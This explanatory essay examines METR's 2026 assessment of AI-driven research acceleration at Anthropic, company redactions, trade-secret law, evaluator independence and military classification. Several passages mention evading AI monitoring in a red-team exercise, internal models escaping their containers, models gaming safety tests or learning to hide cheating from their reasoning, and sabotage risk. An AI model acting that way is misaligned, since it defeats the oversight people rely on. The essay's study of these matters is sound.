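The work behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) began before the new terms, on 12 August, and ended on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a longer list from METR that includes metrics for different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

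*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. The assessment is therefore an outside analysis of the company's own records. It can correct a misleading interpretation of those records but is less likely to expose errors in the records themselves.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, one year would bring as large a gain on the index as nearly two years did before.

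| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. The range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and most of these fit the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same range and the same lower figure for all developers. METR suggested that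 this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though not everyone on the team agreed. Well-specified tasks have clear goals and results that can be graded. Nobody knows how far the gains extend to messier work. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

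Access to internal data affected even the public part of the analysis. The scores of newer internal models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone with only the released models could have argued this. The internal scores also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, which Anthropic had already published, to 1.9. METR dated each internal model by the day most employees could use it, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

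### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace had doubled, without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

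The published evidence for the 80% is thin. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Employees who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and even that may overrate them. Staff at the same company disagreed about how much of the overall speed-up came from AI.

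Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The calculation assumes that progress comes from training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.

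Cotra's range is four to nine times, and about ten after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, which is close to the 12 in the Slack polls. This agreement doesn't confirm METR's estimate, because the calculation assumes that AI caused a doubling. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, the same arithmetic would give only about 2.6 times the labour. Still, an outsider could do this calculation with a few published numbers, and anyone who disagrees can change an assumption and redo it.

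### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information, and it could freely state its highest-level conclusions. Readers saw those conclusions without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, because Anthropic had redacted it.

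METR included a table of what it had seen but could not disclose. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden material covered important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table was difficult to write because some redactions are hard to describe without revealing their content. Cotra notes that the missing passages include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, though they can argue about the 1.9.

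Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. The argument is serious, because a description of how one company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same, and people who worry about a race have more reason than most to keep such a description confidential. But a company that only wanted to protect its business would make the same argument. Anthropic alone decided what to cut, and readers can't tell whether a rounded figure or a short summary in place of the redacted details would have done any harm.

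METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models and found the redactions justified on balance. In November 2026, however, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for redacting without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. Full publication might therefore have produced a better argument without settling the question.

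### Two versions of the August Risk Report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements in August 2026 with what the company had written privately. Anthropic's Risk Reports explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors as the company's view.

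Brinsa describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

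The public wording wasn't false, since it matched the company's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. Two matters because, as Cotra summarises Anthropic's scaling policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when the company sees or expects twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when automation is a plausible cause. A reader of the public report would have thought the company was safely below that level, while a reader of the private one would have thought it was about there.

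METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had passed the level for dramatic acceleration, whereas the company's filing for its stock-market listing said only that it "may imminently meet" that level.

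An outsider could have discovered the difference between the two versions only by reading both. This is probably the clearest benefit of METR's access, and it required very little technical evidence. But it came about twelve weeks after the public report. By then, Anthropic was planning to list its shares later that month, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

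### Evidence before verification

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the debate about outside evaluators has turned to verification too early. An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be true or false. Companies' claims about loss-of-control risk, the danger that humans will lose control of advanced AI, are mostly too general for that. Researchers have no settled way to measure the risk, and a model may do well on a safety benchmark because it learned in training to game such tests. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and finding several ways to test them.

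They should also practise evidence transparency, which means publishing as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge difficult questions for themselves. Cotra expects this to help the companies too. Engineers at one developer often learn about another's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could also contribute. The public could also judge whether an evaluator had been thorough or had gone easy on the company.

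An earlier METR review supports that last point. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined what Anthropic had written in February about the risk of its models automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own view partly on tests and other evidence that appeared later. If METR had published only its conclusion, readers would have learned that it agreed with Anthropic, but not that the survey was poor.

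Cotra admits that complete transparency is impossible. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. The Anthropic assessment is a harder case because the evidence concerned how to make AI more capable. Evidence transparency is easier to defend for safeguards than for research methods, because everyone is safer when rivals copy a good way to monitor models, but copying a good way to train them faster speeds up the race that Cotra would like to slow down. Evaluators will often want to study safeguards and research methods at once.

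### The case for confidential audits

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues make the main opposing case in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They argue that publication can't close the gap between companies and the public, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. They want auditors with deep, secure access to check companies' claims and compare their practices with standards. The auditors would then state how much confidence their work supports, using four assurance levels. The lowest level is a short audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

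Financial audits already work roughly like this. An investor reads the auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices, and a company can show the auditor a contract it would never publish. Employees may also speak more freely if they don't expect to be quoted publicly. And a clear opinion is more useful than a pile of data to an insurer or a hospital deciding whether to buy a product.

But investors can rely on these opinions partly because accounting standards define what correct accounts are, regulators inspect the auditors, and courts can hold auditors liable for careless work. Cotra has the better argument here, because loss-of-control risk has no comparable standard and a signed opinion about it could make a guess look like a measurement.

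Verification works better for narrower claims, such as a company's promise to wait a fixed number of days before using a new model to develop the next one, or to have human experts review a certain share of changes to its training process. An auditor with access to the logs could check either promise and publish whether the company kept it, without revealing how the training works. Confidential audits could start with such promises while researchers work out how to measure the larger risks.

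Amodei's comparison with banking is less reassuring for public monitoring than it sounds. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but their findings are normally secret, partly because publishing them could start a run. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings against it. The public learned the number the following month from the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision. Supervisors had seen many of the problems, but the bank had not fixed them in time, and depositors had no way to know about them.

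Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms, including social media, must have an independent audit each year of whether they meet their duties under the law. They choose and pay the auditor, and they may remove confidential passages from the report, but they must publish the rest. A similar rule for AI developers would be better than letting them decide whether to invite evaluators, even if the early reports weren't very informative.

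### Access by invitation

Anthropic deserves credit for cooperating with METR well beyond what the law required, but it could also change the scope of the assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. Many citizens would have liked to see that figure, and a regulator could have insisted on it.

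Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. METR later published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic in its November assessment. Its staff were evidently willing to disagree with Anthropic, but the arrangement gave them no power to act on the disagreement.

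The shortage of people is harder to fix than the contract. The assessment team had the equivalent of two and a half evaluators for a company with thousands of employees. AI companies also compete for the few people qualified to do this work. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Donations can pay for more evaluators, but training them takes time. A rule barring anyone with friends or former colleagues at a developer would leave very few.

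METR also does a large share of the published work. Since March 2026 its staff have reviewed several Anthropic risk reports, evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and tested the systems both companies use to monitor their internal AI agents. In the OpenAI exercise, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks looking for ways round the monitoring and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified the fixes. Small embedded teams can evidently find faults that a company's own staff missed. However, few others are in a position to notice problems that METR itself misses.

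Each evaluator with access is also another possible source of leaks. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and later tried to reach its internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses (METR, 2026). It has six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted levels its researchers refer to unreleased models only by codenames (METR, 2026). Companies are reasonable to ask for such precautions, but the precautions also make it expensive for a small newcomer to become an evaluator.

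The more subtle danger is that evaluators become careful about what they write. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, relied on good relations with all four, and a company could leave without any public announcement. Readers of such a report can't know which companies stayed away or what an evaluator decided not to push for. METR lists no Chinese developer among its past partners in such assessments.

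Mowshowitz accepts the November redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Legislators could then judge whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether Anthropic had good reason to redact it. The public would still be relying on someone else's judgement, but it would be the judgement of elected officials who would not need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

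## Trade secrets as a limit on what the public learns

Anthropic could cut passages from METR's November assessment because METR had agreed to this in return for access. Companies are in a strong position to demand such terms because the law protects valuable business information whether or not the public needs it.

### The legal definition

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers almost any business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. Its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must be valuable because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has nearly the same test. Nobody has to register a trade secret, and it has no fixed expiry date. In practice a company decides what its secrets are, and a court usually examines that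 decision only if somebody sues.

Both laws allow rivals to make the same discovery independently, or to buy a product and take it apart. Looking from outside is usually lawful too, but not always. In 1970 a US appeals court ruled against two photographers who had flown over an unfinished DuPont chemical plant, where a secret process was still visible from above. Epoch AI's method of estimating data-centre capacity looks much safer legally, because the cooling equipment it counts stands permanently in the open and anyone can buy the pictures.

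The laws differ more in their exceptions for the public interest. The EU directive protects people who reveal a secret while exercising freedom of expression, including press freedom, or who expose wrongdoing in order to protect the general public interest. The American act gives immunity for reporting a suspected violation of law, but only in confidence to an official or a lawyer, or in a sealed court filing. It has no similar exception for telling the public. Much of what citizens would like to know about AI, such as how far internal models are ahead of public ones, involves no wrongdoing.

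Legislatures can still require publication. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government might owe compensation if it promised confidentiality and then released the data. But a company that submitted data knowing that the law allowed disclosure had no such claim. A law that announces in advance what companies must publish is therefore easier to defend against these claims than one that releases information companies have already submitted. Courts might not fully apply the case to American AI companies, though, because Monsanto was getting permission to sell pesticides in return for its data, and AI companies don't yet need permission to sell a model.

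### Contracts and records requests

Contracts can keep information confidential even if it would not qualify as a trade secret. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. In one, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and anything testers create or discover by using them. If a tester found that an unreleased model could plan a cyberattack, that finding would be confidential. Testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish.

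Under one excerpt from OpenAI's agreements, a model counts as unreleased if the public does not have it on the proposed publication date, so findings about a model that OpenAI never released could stay confidential for a very long time. Under another, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but those covering trade secrets do not. In practice, OpenAI has approved several publications, including METR's report on GPT-5. It also deserves some credit for publishing the excerpts, since the agreements make their own terms confidential.

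Citizens can't easily get around these contracts by asking the government for what companies have told it. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a US federal agency, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from outside. From 1974, many courts applied this exemption only if release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in 2019, in a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each store received in food stamps. Information is now confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Congress had told agencies in 2016 to withhold records only if they foresaw harm from release, but courts disagree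 about how much more this requires agencies to show. A journalist who asked for the results of a voluntary government test of an unreleased model would probably get very little.

### What secrecy protects

A company may need years of failed experiments to find a better way of training a model, while a rival could copy the method from a few pages of description. Patents are a poor substitute for secrecy because they require the inventor to publish the method, and the inventor could hardly tell whether a competitor was using it in the competitor's own data centre. Companies that could not keep their methods secret would have less reason to pay for the experiments.

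Theft is also a danger. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Secrecy may also make AI safer by slowing the race, if the leading company uses its extra time to test its models.

Still, secrecy can make the documents that the public relies on less useful. In a Tech Brew (2025) article on a transparency report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, an interviewee named Robusto said that companies have some incentive not to keep their documentation up to date, because competitors can use whatever a company reveals.

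Trade secrecy can harm an individual. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a score from COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The software's developer treated its formula for weighing the factors as a trade secret. The formula would have been useful to a competitor, but Loomis also needed it to check the calculation and challenge his score. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, though it required warnings about the software's limits.

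### The negotiations over evaluators' reports

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two sources familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared for their trade secrets, since evaluators who worked inside one company might take what they learned to a rival.

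One safeguard under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but staff might speak less freely in front of a colleague whose job was to listen for secrets. The ban would make it harder to compare companies, especially if it applied to whole evaluation organisations, because few are qualified to do this work.

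The companies' position changed during the talks, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Until at least 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators chose their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that new evaluators needed its approval for reports while they got to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it normally cut confidential details and let evaluators disclose any large cuts.

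Neither reply fits easily with the terms that the companies or their evaluators have published. Anthropic had worked with METR for years but still cut facts from the METR assessment published three weeks later, so its statement is accurate only if "what to publish" means the conclusions. The terms in OpenAI's excerpts from November 2025 required approval before publication, so OpenAI has either loosened its terms or described them too favorably. Letting a company delete facts from an assessment limits the evaluator's independence, even if the company can't change the conclusions.

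Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but both companies' replies confirm that they keep some control over what evaluators publish. Less restrictive terms also seem possible. According to Stan, Reuters saw a contract that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, and some laboratories already use it.

### Sorting the disputed facts

Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. The size of the overlap depends on the kind of information. The ratings below are rough judgements.

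| Fact | Value to a rival | Value to the public | What a company could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used | Moderate: shows which projects the company is betting on | Moderate: shows how fast it is expanding and how much it spends on safety | Rounded totals and the share for safety |
| Training methods | High: a rival could copy them | Usually low, but high if a method could hide dangerous behaviour | Whether it uses such methods, without the details |
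| Internal test scores | Low to moderate: show what is possible but not how | High: show what hidden models can do | Scores on public benchmarks |
| Staff productivity | Moderate: shows where AI helps most | High: shows whether AI is speeding up AI research | An overall range and how the company measured it |
| Incidents | Low for counts, higher for full logs | High: show how often safeguards fail | Counts and rates by severity, with details after repair |

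METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three subjects on which the public needs more evidence: incidents inside companies, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up gains in AI abilities. Most facts of this kind describe results, which rivals can't copy.

Training methods are the hardest case. METR wants to know whether a company's training may suppress evidence of misbehaviour instead of the misbehaviour. For example, penalising a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating might teach it to cheat without saying so. To answer METR, a company has to disclose something about how it trains its models. It could say whether it penalises such reasoning without describing the rest of its method, but in some cases a useful answer would also help a competitor.

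### A count of escapes

In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions. One question was how many times in the past year an internal Anthropic model had acted outside its authorised container, the closed-off part of a computer system it is supposed to stay in.

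If the answer were 40, a rival could not use that number to train a better model, though its sales staff might mention it to customers. Anthropic could argue that the number therefore has commercial value, and a court might agree. But customers who avoid a product because of its safety record are making a reasonable choice, and trade-secret law should not exist to prevent it.

The number would mean more to the public with a rate beside it. If the models ran two million sessions that year, 40 escapes would be 20 per million. But anyone who knows both the count and the rate can work out the number of sessions, and a rival could benefit from knowing how heavily Anthropic uses AI in its own research.

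Anthropic could avoid this by publishing the exact rate of escapes but giving the count only as a wide range, such as 10 to 99. If the rate were 20 escapes per million sessions, a rival would learn only that there were between half a million and five million sessions. Citizens would still know roughly how many escapes occurred and whether they were becoming rarer. Someone outside the company should define an escape, because otherwise the company could improve its record by changing the definition.

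The full logs, by contrast, may contain customers' data, internal code or unpatched security holes. Anthropic would have good reason to keep them from the public, but much less reason to keep them from a congressional committee or an evaluator with proper security.

### Delays, ranges and intermediaries

Delayed release works best for facts that lose their value to rivals faster than their value to the public. An old training method may be of little use to a competitor but could still help researchers check what the company claimed at the time. Delay is a bad way to handle warnings. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow by about 60% in 90 days and almost fiftyfold in two years. One of OpenAI's contracts sets a two-year period, and a finding that old would be mostly out of date.

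Companies can publish ranges earlier than exact figures because ranges give rivals less detail. They already use vague ones. According to Benzinga, Anthropic wrote in August that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, which could mean 65% or 95%. A range of 80% to 90% would have been much more informative to readers and still of little use to rivals. An outsider should set the ranges in advance, because a company that sets its own can choose the boundaries that make it look best. Anthropic gave a range of this kind when it said that its speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two.

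A trusted intermediary can see the exact figures and report what they mean. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries (*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). How much citizens learn will depend on those summaries. At the very least, an intermediary should say whether redacted evidence affected its conclusions. In its pilot report on four companies, METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers could trust that report more than the November one, where redacted information had been important. But they can only read such a statement if they know an evaluation took place, and METR sometimes treats even the developer's name as confidential.

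### A neutral judge of redactions

Companies' redactions would be easier to accept if someone outside the company decided which ones were justified. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how an outside reviewer might do this. Anthropic had written a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly undermine the company's work. METR read the unredacted version and examined five redactions. It considered their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

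Anthropic had labelled four of the five passages as intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that disclosing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that part of one passage could have been public with little harm. These findings are useful because readers could not have reached them on their own.

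However, someone who judges redactions sees only what a company wrote and then removed, not facts it left out of the draft. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its automated checks on training had failed to run for 4% of the training environments, and that a test of the model's ability to hide unwanted actions had flaws. METR disclosed both points, but it did not examine whether Anthropic should have included such things in its report, and it had no power to restore any text.

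In 2009 researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, began asking the drug company Roche for its full trial reports on Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments were stockpiling. Britain alone spent £424 million on it. Roche handed over the reports in 2013. The next year the researchers concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Other researchers have judged the drug more favourably, but until 2013 outsiders could not use the full reports to debate how well it worked.

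The European Medicines Agency decided in 2014 to publish the clinical reports behind its decisions on new medicines. Companies can propose redactions, but the agency decides whether to accept them. In the first year, it rejected about three-quarters of the redactions they proposed on commercial grounds. In 2020 the EU's highest court confirmed, in cases about requests for such reports, that a company must explain specifically how release would harm it. The agency suspended most of the programme between 2018 and 2023, first because Brexit forced it to move from London and then because of the pandemic, so a neutral reviewer of redactions also needs enough staff.

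Drug companies have less to lose from this openness than AI companies do. Patents and fixed periods of exclusivity protect a medicine after its data become public, while a published training method has little protection. The agency can also refuse to authorise a medicine if the company withholds data. The precedent is therefore a stronger argument for publishing test results and safety data than for publishing methods.

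### Full research openness

The transparency plan in AI 2040, a scenario with policy proposals for advanced AI, goes much further. It assumes a verified agreement between the United States and China to make AI development safe and limit how fast companies improve their methods. Companies would do their research in monitored data centres, and almost all of their code, experiments and training runs would be public. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay inside those data centres, along with much of the training data. The plan would also limit outgoing data to about a megabyte per second. A thief using the whole connection would need about twelve days to copy a one-terabyte model, and everything sent out would go into a public record.

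The main argument for the plan is that outside experts could check companies' safety arguments, instead of leaving this to officials who depend on company staff for advice. The plan would also make it harder to train a hidden political bias into a model. And if every discovery became public immediately, companies would have less reason to race for the next one.

By the plan's very rough estimate, about 67% of progress in methods would leak to outsiders under full openness, and about 47% if auditors published redacted reports. Under the second system, researchers could still go home and take what they knew with them. Reducing leakage to 14% would require keeping them on site with no outside communication. If these guesses are even roughly right, ordinary secrecy protects much less than companies hope, and full openness would leak about 20 percentage points more than the audited system.

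Openness would still speed up competitors somewhat. Rivals can learn which approach is working from even a chart of internal test scores, and the chart can help them raise money to copy it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The release showed that the approach worked, but OpenAI kept the method and the model's full reasoning secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described how it was trained. Keeping the method secret gained OpenAI a few months at most, and the demonstration probably helped others choose the same direction.

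Defenders of openness reply that serious rivals are already moving as fast as they can, and that hostile states will learn the important secrets by spying. During the Second World War the US government hid the atomic bomb project from nearly all of Congress, but Soviet spies got detailed designs. This is a good argument against keeping secrets from legislators but a weaker one for publishing methods, because the spies helped the Soviet Union, and publication would have helped every other country as well.

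A company that publishes its research alone gives its rivals an advantage, but if a rule made every company publish, each would also learn from the others. Companies might then invest less in research they would otherwise have kept secret, because it would be less profitable. But a closer race could leave each company with less time for safety, and careful companies might end up teaching reckless ones. It is hard to tell which effect would be larger.

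Without an agreement like the one AI 2040 assumes, foreign developers could read whatever domestic developers disclosed without publishing anything themselves. A national rule would do better to cover test scores, incident rates and the pace of research. This would give citizens most of what they need and foreign rivals few methods to copy.

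## Classified information and military AI

Officials classify information when they judge that its release could harm national security, and insiders who reveal it can go to prison. Much of what citizens might want to know about military AI is classified. A surprising amount is unclassified but still unavailable to the public, either because no law requires anyone to publish it or because officials have removed it from a website.

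### How information becomes classified

Most American classification rests on a presidential order, which a later president can replace without asking Congress. President Obama issued *Executive Order 13526* in 2009, and the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, still treated its rules as current in December 2025.

An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority, which belongs to the president, the vice-president, agency heads and people who hold it by written delegation. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of military installations. The official must also reasonably expect an unauthorised release to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage.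 Information is Top Secret if the expected damage is "exceptionally grave", Secret if it is "serious", and Confidential if it is less than serious.

These officials make only the original decision. Anyone who later copies or summarises the information must carry the markings over, often using a written guide, so a bad guide can spread mistakes to thousands of documents. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes a review of nine guides, including some from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight broke the rules in some way. The sample is small and some of the faults were minor, but three of the guides gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much to the reader's judgment.

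Obama's order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified. These are good rules, but usually only other insiders can tell whether an official has broken them. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilian engineers, because the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. The judges did not read the report. Made public decades later, it contained little about the equipment but showed that the Air Force had skipped changes meant to stop the engines overheating. The case concerned a courtroom privilege, not classification, but officials face the same temptation to hide mistakes when they classify information.

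The first exemption in the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold records that officials have properly classified. Judges have been able to check the classification since 1974, though they usually defer to officials' predictions of the harm that disclosure would cause. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA used in a secret attempt to raise a Soviet submarine.

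The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave about 867 Glomar responses in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of War's *Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Report to the Department of Justice* (2026). It cited the first exemption for 589 of them. Glomar responses were a small share of the 70,441 requests it processed, and delay probably affects far more people. The backlog grew 42%, from 21,436 requests to 30,476 (the report gives 27%, which doesn't match its own figures).

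In Britain, the Ministry of Defence can withhold information whose release would be likely to harm the armed forces, but it must weigh that harm against the public interest in release, and a requester can complain to an independent commissioner. The law doesn't require this weighing for information from the intelligence agencies. The American exemption doesn't require it for any properly classified record. Obama's order mentions the public interest but, as the Congressional Research Service points out, doesn't define the term.

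### Known and unsuspected secrets

A Glomar response is frustrating because the person asking can't tell whether there is a secret at all. Secrets can be shallow, meaning citizens know they exist, or deep, meaning nobody outside suspects them, but the line between the two is not always sharp. The US government set up the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, in 1961 and did not officially admit it existed until 1992, but reporters had found out long before. The legal scholar David Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), proposed judging a secret's depth by how many people know it exists, who they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

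Dennis Thompson argues that a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding something. His rule allows many shallow secrets, which citizens know exist, but no deep ones, because citizens can't consent to what they don't suspect. Rahul Sagar objects that officials themselves decide what counts as policy and what counts as detail. An army could announce that it uses "AI to support operations" and claim that its secret is now shallow, even though readers would have learned almost nothing.

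Military targeting is a good test of the rule, which requires an army to disclose that it uses AI to propose targets. An army can do this without describing its sensors, though there might be a case for briefly hiding a new sensor that works only while the enemy is unaware of it. The United States has in effect made this disclosure. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, suggested hundreds of targets during the war in Iran with help from Anthropic's Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that humans make the decisions. In that answer, he did not say how long they spend on each suggestion or how often they reject one.

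Current targets can stay secret, but the case for hiding them weakens after a strike because the enemy then knows what was hit. An army could later publish how many strikes began with a suggestion from software and how many civilians those strikes killed.

The error rate is harder, partly because a targeting system has several. Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. The software recognises 60 of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 civilian ones. It therefore misses 40% of the military vehicles, and 99 of the 159 vehicles it flags, or 62%, are civilian, even though it classifies 99% of the civilian vehicles correctly.

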